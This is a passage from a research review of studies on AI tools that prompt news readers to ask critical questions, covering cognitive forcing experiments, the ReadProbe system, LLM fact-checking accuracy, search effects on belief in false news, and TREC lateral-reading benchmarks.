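Students who received prompts searched for an average of 4.9 topics, compared with 2.6 for the others. They were also more likely to pursue an idea with follow-up questions (80% against 50%). Both differences were statistically significant. The students with prompts also opened more sources and asked more critical questions, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Singh and colleagues tested nine such measures. With a strict correction for the number of tests, the result for topics would be borderline and the result for follow-up questions would fall well short of significance.

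The topic count also measures something close to what students were prompted to do. The researchers counted advantages and disadvantages as separate topics, so a student who was told to look for missing perspectives and then searched for disadvantages would score a point. This shows that students followed the advice, but not that they became better at judging what they found. They were not significantly more likely to say that the experience had challenged their strong beliefs.

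The clearest benefit of the prompts may have been that fewer students gave up early. Six of the 20 students without prompts finished within ten minutes, and four of those six had submitted only the essay topic. Only one student with prompts stopped that soon. Those who stopped early tended to think the first answer was enough, partly because it was general and matched what they already believed. A stronger model might give a fuller first answer, which could make stopping early even more tempting.

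### Critiques of an AI's suggestions

Drosos and colleagues placed critiques, which they call "provocations", beside an AI's shortlisting suggestions. The provocations are statements but serve the same purpose as questions. The study was about office tasks rather than news. Half of the participants chose charities for local grants, with priority for children, and half chose films for a family night of bad movies.

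For the charities, the AI might suggest ranking applications by the amount requested, with the critique that a larger grant doesn't guarantee more impact. Participants could then change the criterion, give it less weight or ignore the critique.

People who saw critiques produced more varied shortlists. For charities, the typical similarity between two people's lists was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without them, on a scale where 1 means identical. For films, it was 0.55 with critiques and 0.77 without them. Neither difference was statistically significant, and more variety doesn't mean better choices. The two groups took almost the same number of actions in the software, 155 and 152.

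On one questionnaire item, people who saw critiques were less likely to say they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong, averaging 3.08 out of 5 against 4.08 for people who saw none. Drosos and colleagues suggest that the first group may have relied too much on the critiques. Someone who sees a list of a suggestion's weaknesses may assume there are no others. But the two questionnaires on reflection had 30 items between them, so one or two would be likely to differ by chance. Three items differed, and the group that saw critiques scored lower on all three.

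The recordings of people thinking aloud are more encouraging. One participant realised that ranking charities by past performance would count against new ones, which had not yet built a record. Another wasn't sure what "box office performance" measured until a critique raised it, and then gave it less weight. Even critiques that people rejected sometimes led them to explain what did matter.

Drosos and colleagues think their numerical measures missed these moments because the moments were rare, the measures were unsuitable and the groups were small. This is plausible, but they chose examples that occurred only among people who saw critiques. The examples therefore show what a critique can prompt someone to notice, not how often this happens. People who already knew a subject well also found nothing new in some critiques. A stronger model could fix this by writing more specific critiques.

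### Making people think first

These prompts draw on an older idea called cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick judgement so that a person has to think. It comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to complete a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out another illness before settling on a diagnosis. With an AI tool, it often means making people think before they see the AI's answer.

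*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of this. One made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The AI was a simulation that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

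| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. It also made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that people who had to think first also rejected a few more good suggestions. Media literacy tips that make readers doubt accurate news have a similar problem. With a more accurate AI, forcing would help less, but people would still have to wait or decide first every time.

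People also rated the forcing designs as more complex and, on average, liked and trusted them slightly less, though the differences in liking and trust were not significant. As in the earlier experiment on fat in meals, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

A later experiment suggests that the drawback depends on the question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. After seeing the draft, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. A second had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked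 "Proceed".

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel harder. Asking both questions seemed to add nothing and may have done harm. But users thought the what-if question was more helpful.

Both experiments required people to wait, click or answer. The blog post *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022) urges some caution about claims that a small nudge has a big effect. That caution applies even more to a question people can ignore.

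### Whether people read optional questions

Some people clearly do read the questions. The slower reading in the textbook study suggests that people took them in, and students in the Perplexity study changed their searches in response to prompts. But the researchers were paying these people to complete a task, and in the Perplexity study someone was watching. In the textbook study, the questions were beside the text, and people had to click a button after each paragraph to reveal the next. Someone reading the news at home has fewer reasons to stop and read the questions.

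Even in these studies, people skipped some prompts. Of the five types in the Perplexity study, students most often failed to remember seeing the comprehension prompts, which usually arrived during pauses, when students may have been deep in thought. Other students said they ignored prompts that appeared while they were writing. One student who was asked to write a summary had Perplexity write one and then summarised that. In the shortlisting study, one participant compared some critiques to the "fluff" warning text they were used to ignoring. Others said they would pay less attention to critiques if they were in a hurry or the task didn't matter much.

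A small addition to the CoNewsReader study came closest to ordinary use: two people browsed four posts however they liked. They usually began with the main points and used the critical questions only for subjects that interested them or were contentious. For other posts, they often read just the post and the main points and checked whether commenters were for or against it. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed eight people who rarely read comments. Seven enjoyed the tool but said they might use it only when they wanted to read something in depth. Three thought it took some of the fun out of social media.

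One solution is to make answering compulsory. *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025) required each participant in a two-week course to answer at least 18 critical-thinking questions about six research papers. This can work in a course, where people have agreed to take part, but it is harder to impose on someone who can close a browser extension. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the researcher Riva argues that doctors and lawyers may accept this friction, but that consumers usually abandon systems that make them think, even when the effort would improve their decisions.

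People may also skip questions just when they most need them. One of the eight people who rarely read comments said he seldom saw a need to think critically unless the news conflicted with what he already knew. Similarly, a student in the Perplexity study reported not considering that the answers might be wrong, because they matched what the student had expected. If this is common, readers will use optional questions mostly on articles they already doubt.

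Optional questions may also be most helpful to the people who need them least. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much their participants enjoyed thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of meal choices that were the best possible from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it more. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a statistically significant change. The gap could be wider with optional questions, since people who dislike effort can ignore them. Better models can make questions more relevant and perhaps time them better, but they may not narrow this gap.

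## Questions answered from other web sources

Pairing questions with answers predates chatbots. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), crowdworkers checked claims using short briefings. They rated lists of questions and answers helpful twice as often as collections of passages. Some said the briefing had given them an idea of what to search for.

### ReadProbe

Zhang and Pradeep (2023), in *READPROBE*, automated both the questions and the answers. (This is the same Zhang whose thesis supplied the wildfire example.) A reader pastes in a claim, a post or an article of up to 2,000 words and clicks a button. The tool then takes four steps:

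1. GPT-3.5 writes five simple, varied questions that the text raises but does not answer.
2. The program sends each question to Microsoft's Bing search engine as a separate query and keeps the top three pages.
3. It cuts each page into segments of 256 words and keeps the two segments from each page that are most similar to the question.
4. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 writes an answer of at most 100 words from those six segments, with a citation for every sentence.

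To measure similarity in the third step, an OpenAI model turns the question and each segment into long lists of numbers, or vectors. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The program then calculates the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the segment's vector s:

cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The score reflects whether a segment matches the question's topic, not whether it is true, so a page that repeats a false claim can score as high as a page that refutes it.

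The program used segments because GPT-3.5 could then read only about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. One version of GPT-4 could read several whole pages, but Zhang and Pradeep noticed no improvement in its answers, and segments were cheaper and faster. Current models can read far more, so this limit no longer matters much.

Each question must make sense without the article because Bing receives only the question. If ReadProbe asked "Is he right that they have been declining?" about the wildfire article, a reader would understand, but Bing could not identify "he" or "they." "Have wildfires in Canada declined since 1980?" works for both. The instructions to the model therefore rule out pronouns and anything else that depends on the text. Zhang and Pradeep found that stating this rule explicitly improved the questions and made it harder for malicious input to hijack the model.

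The worked example for ReadProbe is an opinion piece claiming that vaccines insert microchips and urging people to oppose future vaccines for cancer and heart disease. Two of ReadProbe's questions are about a supposed link between vaccines and deaths among young people. The others are about microchips, mRNA vaccines and the future of vaccines. ReadProbe never labels the piece false, but the first three answers contradict it so directly that almost any reader would see that it is.

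The instructions for writing answers conflict slightly. The model has to leave out irrelevant text, but it also has to cite every page at least once, which encourages it to use even an irrelevant page. It sometimes left a page out anyway, and the tool then showed the reader which one.

Zhang and Pradeep ran no formal evaluation of ReadProbe. Users could click "I like this one" under an answer, and early feedback was very positive, but the researchers wrote that testing whether the tool helps readers would require a large study with a control group.

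### Searching in rounds

ReadProbe writes all its questions before it searches, so it can't follow up on what it finds. A fact-checker who learned that Milloy publishes JunkScience.com might next ask who funds it. Zhang's thesis describes a later system that can do this:

1. An LLM reads the article and writes five search queries, with a reason for each.
2. For each query, the program uses keywords to narrow a collection of 114 million text segments to 1,000. A small neural network ranks these and keeps the best 20, and the LLM picks up to three of them, preferably from different sources.
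3. The LLM checks whether it has enough evidence, under instructions to be sceptical. If something is missing, it describes the gap and returns to the first step. It can do this for up to five rounds.
4. It writes the ten most important questions for a reader to ask about the article.
5. It writes a report of up to 250 words that addresses those questions and cites its sources.

The system can draw on up to 75 segments, compared with ReadProbe's 30. It also keeps its search queries separate from the questions it shows the reader. ReadProbe uses the same sentence for both, although a good question for a reader can work poorly as a search query.

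The third step is the most useful addition, but it depends on the model identifying missing information. If the first round returns only counts of fires, the model may treat them as an answer to Milloy's claim and never search for the area burned.

With GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, the system took about two minutes and cost about 50 cents per article. That is a long wait for someone skimming the news, but a publisher could prepare one report and show it to every reader. This version's reports had the highest average score in a 2025 benchmark, though they still left out most of what experts thought readers should know.

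The benchmark also required the system to search a fixed collection from before 2022, so for the wildfire article it could have found Milloy's background and older research on fires, but nothing about the smoke over New York. Connecting the system to the live web would solve this problem.

### Asking for a verdict

In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, Quelle and Bovet (2023) used searches of this kind differently, only to help a model reach a verdict on a claim. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote Google queries, read the titles and short extracts of ten results, and then either searched again or judged the claim. After three rounds, the model had to decide. It gave its verdict with a reason and its sources.

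They tested the models on 3,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale, 500 for each rating. The program removed PolitiFact's pages from the search results. The table counts GPT-4 as correct if it put a claim in the same half of the scale as PolitiFact did.

| PolitiFact's rating | GPT-4 correct without search | GPT-4 correct with search |
|---|---|---|
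| Pants on fire | 92% | 94% |
| False | 88% | 86% |
| Mostly false | 69% | 56% |
| Half true | 52% | 67% |
| Mostly true | 79% | 81% |
| True | 71% | 85% |

Across the six ratings, searching raised GPT-4's average accuracy only from 75% to 78%. GPT-3.5 started lower and gained more, going from 64% to 73%. Searching also made GPT-4 more inclined to accept claims. Its gains were mostly on claims in the upper half of the scale, and it became clearly worse at rejecting claims that were mostly false.

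Even with search, GPT-4 chose PolitiFact's exact rating for only about a third of the claims. Some of these disagreements mattered little. Donald Trump said that the Obama administration had given Iran "$400 million in ransom payment cash". PolitiFact rated this mostly false because experts said the payment was not a ransom. The model confirmed the payment, reported that people disputed whether it was a ransom, and rated the claim half true. The ratings fall in opposite halves of the scale, but a reader would learn much the same thing from either explanation.

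Newer models would very probably do better on both measures. The more lasting difference between the tools is that ReadProbe shows readers the questions it asked, so they may notice a missing one. That is harder for readers who get only a verdict and a reason.

### Poor questions

Any of these tools can go wrong at several points. For example, a tool checking the claim that Canadian wildfires have been declining since 1980 might ask, "Have wildfires in Canada declined since 1980?" The question makes sense without the article, but it doesn't specify whether to count fires or hectares burned. A better question would ask how both have changed.

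In the thesis, Zhang's question quotes Milloy's sentence and asks whether it is accurate. The question is clear to a reader, but anyone who pasted it into a search engine would be searching for pages that share Milloy's wording.

In one of Quelle and Bovet's examples, a poor query causes an error. In 2014, the politician Paul Ryan said that the brewers Miller and Anheuser-Busch were no longer American companies. PolitiFact rated this true because their parent companies were overseas. The model searched for Miller's "current ownership and headquarters", found pages reporting that Molson Coors had bought out its overseas partner in 2016, and rated the claim false. The model should have searched for who owned both companies in 2014, but it never searched for Anheuser-Busch.

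A stronger model should avoid most mistakes like this. People also write poor queries, and there is much better evidence of what happens when they do.

### Searches that raise belief in false news

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles. In the first and fifth, one group was required or encouraged to search online before judging, and another group was not. In the other three, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common rating counted as correct.

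The table shows how searching changed the share of people who rated an article true, in percentage points. The last column gives the change in discernment, which Aslett and colleagues did not test for statistical significance.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) | −5.0 |
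| 3. Same articles, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. New articles about Covid-19, same people before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) | −3.7 |
| 5. New articles, separate groups, with browsing records | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their rating to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their rating to false.

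Searching usually made people believe true articles more as well, so the main effect was to make them less sceptical. This isn't always bad, since most news is true. At the rates found in the fifth experiment, someone who searched while reading a feed of 90 true and 10 false articles would accept 13 or 14 more true articles and one more false one.

But that is too optimistic for most readers. The gains on true news were larger for articles from low-quality sources. In most of the experiments, they were small or absent for articles from mainstream sources. Outside an experiment, people may also search mainly about articles they already doubt, which are more likely to be false.

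To find out why belief in false articles rose, the researchers recorded people's Google searches and the results in the fifth experiment. They used ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores the reliability of news sites. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable source, compared with 15% for a true article. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results were at least 10% unreliable, but not among people who saw only very reliable sites. The researchers did not randomly assign the search results, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

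Queries that only repeated the article's headline or URL were much more likely to return unreliable sources. About 9% of queries did this, and 77% of them returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arose because the search found the original article again, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

One headline warned of an "engineered famine" caused by Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that put "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned an unreliable source, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered".

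Reliable outlets had little reason to write about an "engineered" famine, so people who searched for one found mostly sites promoting the idea. Researchers call this kind of gap a data void. An LLM can avoid the problem by searching for "famine risk" or "food shortages" instead. But rewording the search doesn't help when no reliable outlet has covered the story yet.

Searching doesn't always raise belief. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched videos containing misinformation and then searched for information about them. They doubted the videos from the start, and their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after the search. This compares the same people before and after, so something other than the search could have contributed to the drop. Still, searching may help people confirm their doubts about a well-known falsehood but mislead them about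 an unfamiliar story.

AI search tools also have to select sources, and they don't necessarily select better ones. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025. AI search linked to fewer highly credible sources and more sources with low credibility than traditional search did, and its answers varied less. An AI summary can hide disagreements between sources that a person might notice by opening three search results.

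### Convincing but wrong explanations

A tool can ask a good question and find a good page but still produce a bad summary. On a page about Canadian fires, a reader might learn first that there are fewer of them and, 200 words later, that the largest ones burn more land. If ReadProbe split the page into segments between these two points, it might keep only the first, and its answer would be misleading even though it matched the source. Models can also generate claims that their sources do not support.

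Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured what such errors do to people. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Each participant saw one of the following:

- only the claim
- the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia
- an explanation by GPT-3.5, using those paragraphs, of why the claim was true or false
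- two explanations by GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false
- the paragraphs and the single explanation together

The single explanation reached the right conclusion for 78% of the claims. The table divides people's accuracy by whether it did.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
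| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and single explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people with the explanation were right 74% of the time and took one minute per claim, while people with the paragraphs were right 73% of the time and took two and a half minutes. But when the explanation was wrong, people who had it did worse than people who had seen no evidence. Many said that it had sounded convincing, or that they knew nothing about the subject and had to trust it.

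Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not reliably help people when the explanation was wrong. Their accuracy in those cases rose only from 35% to 43%, which could be due to chance. They probably did read the paragraphs, since they took slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone. The result is discouraging for tools that rely on citations to keep readers careful.

Explaining both sides reduced overreliance, but it made people less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. GPT-3.5 could argue well for either side, sometimes by inventing evidence. For example, it supported the false claim that Joe Torre, who managed the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history for wins. It attributed this ranking to Wikipedia, although Torre ranked fifth.

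If people reacted to explanations and paragraphs exactly as they did in this study, explanations from a more accurate model would give better results on average than paragraphs, provided the explanations were right more than about 70% of the time. If the explanations were right 95% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. A strong 2026 model could plausibly be that accurate on claims like these.

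The remaining errors would still mislead most people who saw them. With only 16 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop from 87% to 35% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Wrong and uncertain fact-checks

News headlines are a harder test for a model without search, because it may have no information about the event. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One set of participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each set, one group saw no fact-checks, one saw fact-checks by people, one saw ChatGPT's, and one could click to see ChatGPT's.

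ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. But it labeled only three of the 20 true headlines true, labeled four false, and gave uncertain answers for the other 13.

People who had to see these fact-checks scored 4.5 percentage points lower on discernment than people who saw none, but the difference was not statistically significant. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by making people believe more of the true headlines. This agrees with the earlier evidence that people already reject false news fairly well and need more help accepting true news, help that ChatGPT didn't provide.

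ChatGPT's fact-checks were much less accurate than the human ones, so the study doesn't show that people ignore a good fact-check because an AI wrote it. A current model with web search would probably recognise far more of the true headlines, and the overall result could well be different.

Readers' belief in a true headline fell by 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly labeled it false, and their belief in a false headline rose by 9 points when ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer. Readers may have taken the uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. The finding about uncertain answers comes from only two headlines, but it deserves a follow-up because a tool that withholds verdicts often leaves the question open too.

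When opening the fact-checks was optional, about half of the participants opened most of them and the rest opened only a few. Participants were more likely to believe a false headline if they had opened its fact-check, even though ChatGPT had usually labeled the headline false. This may be because they chose to open fact-checks for headlines they already found plausible.

### Stopping at the summary

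The last possible failure is that the reader reads only the summary. This does little harm if the summary states that Canada has fewer fires but more burned land. But if it mentions only the number of fires, the reader can't tell that anything is missing.

People often stop searching early. According to *The Rise of AI Search*, they click fewer links and spend less time searching when they see an AI summary. In two randomised experiments it describes, people using AI search made fewer queries and finished in half the time of people using traditional search. They were about as accurate when the model was correct, so stopping early is mostly a benefit if the model is reliable.

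Readers can open citations to check an answer, but *The Rise of AI Search* also describes a large experiment in which links and citations made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Zhang and Pradeep included citations partly to help users build trust, and the experiment suggests this will work whether or not the answer deserves it. A better safeguard may be for a second program to check each citation before the reader sees the answer.

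A summary can also influence people when the search results below it are balanced. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested this on 2,004 American participants, using mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified foods. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. The AI summaries influenced participants' attitudes, but the experiment measured only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether people reasoned better or worse.

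Summaries don't always narrow what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a test that The Washington Post ran on its own website in October and November 2024. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results, citing up to five Post articles. The answers spread readers' attention over more diverse news and also increased the overlap in what different readers read. But every source was a Post article, so the AI couldn't cite an unreliable website, and the test measured what people read, not how well they judged it.

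### Search engine or chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) tested whether this makes them reason less well about debated topics. They preregistered the predictions that chatbot users would learn fewer new arguments and show less critical reasoning than search engine users.

The 194 participants each got one of four statements, such as "Bottled water should be banned" or "Social media is good for our society". They listed arguments for and against the statement, then gave their opinion and explained why they held it. They then researched the topic for as long as they liked, using either a plain search engine or a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model. Afterwards they repeated the writing task.

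The researchers scored critical reasoning from 0 to 4, based on the explanation people wrote at the end, with up to two points for coherence and up to two for the perspectives it mentioned. GPT-5 mini did most of the scoring, and its scores matched a researcher's on all 20 responses that the researcher rescored.

| | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Critical reasoning (0–4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
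| Time spent researching | 5 min 29 s | 7 min 59 s |

The results supported neither prediction. The differences in new arguments and critical reasoning were tiny and not statistically significant. Given the margins of error, the true difference in critical reasoning was probably no more than about 0.3 points in either direction. About two-thirds of each group did not change their opinion, and both groups trusted their tool about equally.

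This is reasonable evidence that a chatbot doesn't immediately make people argue worse about familiar subjects, but it is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar claims. Most people have heard the arguments about school uniforms and social media, so neither tool had much to add. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also found that both tools covered the topics well. The score didn't depend on whether people's reasons were true.

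People who started with strong opinions tended to score lower with either tool. The researchers treat this as a question for later work, but it is consistent with the possibility that motivation matters more than the source of the information.

A much larger project suggests the opposite. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen describe experiments by Melumad and Yun with 10,462 people, in which those who learned from LLM summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who used web searches. They also wrote shallower advice, which other people were less likely to follow. Both results can be right, because being able to list arguments about a familiar debate is different from understanding a new subject well enough to advise someone. A delayed test on new topics would help, especially if some participants used a tool that asks questions as well as answering them.

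## How machine-written questions compare with experts' questions

All of these tools have to choose which questions to ask, and even a well-sourced answer is little help if the question is unimportant. For example, a tool that asked only about the health effects of smoke would give a reader of the wildfire article no reason to doubt its claim that fires are declining.

A good investigative question should make sense without the article, cover one topic, and have an answer that someone could find. These features are easy to check. The answer should also be one that could change how much a reader trusts the article, which is harder to check because often no one can tell until the answer is found. Researchers at the University of Waterloo have studied what readers ask, what experts ask, and how closely language models match the experts.

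### What readers ask

In a pilot study, Zhang had 16 people, mostly university students, read six news articles from 2023 and write down what they would need to know to judge how trustworthy each one was. After the third article, they watched a seven-minute video on lateral reading. It advised them to consider the source, question the evidence and compare other coverage.

People wrote an average of 4.4 notes per article before the video and 8.1 after it. The table shows the main kinds of question.

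| What people asked about | Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of a source | 23 | 105 | Is Yellen a Democrat? |
| Details of the evidence | 64 | 74 | Which clinical trial stage is this study at? |
| Where to find the original evidence | 14 | 42 | What is the link to the original study? |
| Background knowledge | 27 | 29 | Is Fort McMurray in Canada? |
| Whether a claim is true | 13 | 29 | Is it true that the credit rating dropped to AA+ from AAA? |
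| Other viewpoints | 4 | 21 | What do other experts say about these figures? |
| Possible flaws in a conclusion | 3 | 17 | Do these results generalize to other populations? |

Questions about source credibility account for about two-fifths of the increase in notes. The video had just told people to ask such questions and shown them examples, so that part of the increase mostly reflects people following its advice. Practice may also have contributed, because everyone saw the video and there was no comparison group to rule it out. The clearest sign of a new idea is that the number of people who asked about other viewpoints rose from two to ten.

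Some of the change may have been plain scepticism. Comments expressing distrust doubled from 11 to 22, while comments expressing trust fell from two to one. Nobody looked up answers or gave a final judgment of the articles, so the study can't show whether the extra questions would have made people more accurate.

The number of background questions hardly changed. One participant, reading an article about a letter on Hunter Biden's laptop, asked what the laptop scandal was. This reader needed the answer to understand the article, though someone who had followed the story would find the question useless.

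Zhang had planned a larger study in which at least ten people would read each article, and a question that many of them asked independently would count as important. In the pilot, however, people attached their notes to highlighted passages, so many questions made no sense on their own. They also didn't rank their questions, so a minor question that occurred to ten people would have counted as much as one that ten people considered crucial. Zhang never ran the larger study, but required self-contained, ranked questions in the next project.

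### Grading questions one at a time

That project was part of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test their search systems on the same tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs TREC and employs the assessors. *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describes the task. For each of 50 news articles, systems had to write ten questions and rank them by importance. Each question had to make sense without the article, cover one topic, fit into 120 characters and have an answer that a single web page could plausibly provide.

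Four groups, including the organisers, submitted 19 sets of questions. They used models such as GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral. For each article, one assessor wrote their own questions, then graded the systems' questions.

| Grade | Points | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 4 | The answer could change a reader's view of the article, and one web page could provide it |
| Very good | 3 | The answer could change a reader's view, but one page might not be enough |
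| Good | 2 | The answer would make a reader more confident in their judgment |
| Okay | 1 | The answer would help a reader understand the topic, but most would not need it to judge the article |
| Not helpful | 0 | The answer would not help a reader judge the article |
| Flawed | −1 | The question is unclear without the article, unrelated to it or incomprehensible |

The main score gives more weight to questions near the top of the list. It divides each question's points, g, by a number that grows with its position, p, and compares the total with that of ten excellent questions:

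score = Σ [g / log₂(p + 1)] ÷ Σ [4 / log₂(p + 1)]

The first question counts in full, the third half as much, and the seventh a third as much. Flawed questions count as zero.

The best system used GPT-4o and scored 0.735. Its questions averaged 2.8 points, just below "very good". Its team was the only one that specifically told its models to question the credibility of the people and organisations an article mentioned. GPT-4 scored 0.577 when the organisers gave it the same instructions and examples they gave the assessors.

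Those instructions explained lateral reading, so the assessors had reason to favour questions about sources. The grades show that GPT-4o could follow the method, but the assessors were only predicting which answers would matter to readers.

Across all 19 sets, about half of the questions were excellent or very good, and 22% were flawed. A newer model should avoid most of the flawed ones, since it is fairly easy to check whether a question makes sense without the article. The assessors also marked repeated questions, but inconsistently, and the organisers discarded those marks. A system could therefore have scored well by asking about the same expert several times.

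### Articles that are hard to question

About 80% of the questions for the three easiest articles were rated excellent or very good, compared with fewer than 20% for the three hardest. The easiest articles named many experts, organisations and surveys, so a model could generate questions such as "Is Steve H. Hanke a credible expert on cryptocurrency?" One of the hardest was a Washington Post report on the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. The models generated questions about which laws protect whistleblowers like her, which are relevant to the topic but do little to help readers judge whether to trust the report.

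Zhang argues that harder articles had problems that weren't visible in the text, so a model would have to search before it could tell what to ask. For example, the wildfire article's sentence about declining fires gives no hint that the area burned has grown, so a model that has only the article may never ask about it.

In the original report on the track, Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation, which is that some hard articles came from highly credible sources and explained subjects such as science, so there was less to question. The three hardest articles seem to fit this explanation slightly better. They were the Haugen report, a short Guardian piece about a Danish children's programme, and a Voice of America article about a global minimum tax.

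The two explanations call for different tools. If an article's problems are hidden, a tool should search more before it writes its questions. If the article has few problems, the tool should write fewer questions, because ten reasons for doubt could make readers distrust a sound article. Only one person graded the questions for each article, so some articles may also have looked hard just because their assessor was strict.

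In an easier second task, systems searched a fixed collection of web pages for answers to some of the submitted questions. The best system usually ranked a useful page first or second, and a basic keyword search did reasonably well. These results leave out questions with fewer than three useful pages, which makes the task look somewhat easier than it was.

Some of the worst searches came from questions that lacked context. For the question "Does the 100-page report from Moab City exist?", ordinary keyword searches found almost nothing useful. When GPT-4o added terms from the article, such as the name Gabby Petito, the search found at least six very useful pages.

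### Whether models and experts ask the same things

The assessors' own questions played no part in the 2024 scores, but Zhang later used them to test how similar people's and models' questions were. The comparison covered 138 lists by assessors and the best set of questions from each of the four groups. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of different words in both lists combined:

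J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A value of 0 means the lists share no words, and 1 means they use exactly the same words. Zhang first removed common words such as "the" and reduced the rest to their stems, so that "fires" and "fire" would match.

| Lists compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two assessors | 0.165 |
| An assessor and a model | 0.169 |
| Two models | 0.210 |

The models' lists were significantly more similar to each other than the expert assessors' lists were. Zhang also emphasises that the models' lists overlapped little with the assessors' lists, but two assessors' lists overlapped about as little with each other.

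The measure is also crude because it compares words, not meaning. "Who pays Steve Milloy?" and "Does the author have financial ties to oil companies?" would have no overlap, but "Does Steve Milloy deny climate change?" and "Does Steve Milloy study climate change?" would score 0.67.

The greater similarity between the models' questions may have simple causes. At least two of the four sets came from OpenAI models, which may tend to write similar questions. The models also had to write exactly ten questions of at most 120 characters each. Assessors had no length limit, and 14 of their lists had fewer than ten questions. Lists of different lengths tend to overlap less, even when they cover the same subjects.

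It isn't clear whether similar lists are a problem. The models may have converged on the most important questions, or they may share a standard way of questioning any article. Zhang also suggests that the assessors' questions may have differed because each asked about what they didn't know. If so, no single list would suit everyone.

### Scoring questions against experts' research

The 2024 grades showed whether each question looked useful, but not whether a list had missed something important. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, in *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, describe a new method for measuring this. (DRAGUN stands for Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News.) The experts now researched the articles before anyone scored the systems:

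1. Three assessors investigated each article independently on the open web, sometimes for several hours.
2. Each wrote about five to ten questions that a reader should ask, with short answers and sources.
3. One of them merged the three lists into a rubric of at most ten questions.
4. That assessor gave each question a weight of 4 ("have to know"), 2 ("good to know") or 1 ("nice to know"). The instructions suggested the highest weight for questions that all three assessors had asked.

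Systems again wrote ten questions per article, this time for 30 articles, most on controversial subjects. An assessor then compared each question in the rubric with the most similar one from each system. A very similar question earned the rubric question's full weight, a similar one earned half, and any other earned nothing. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

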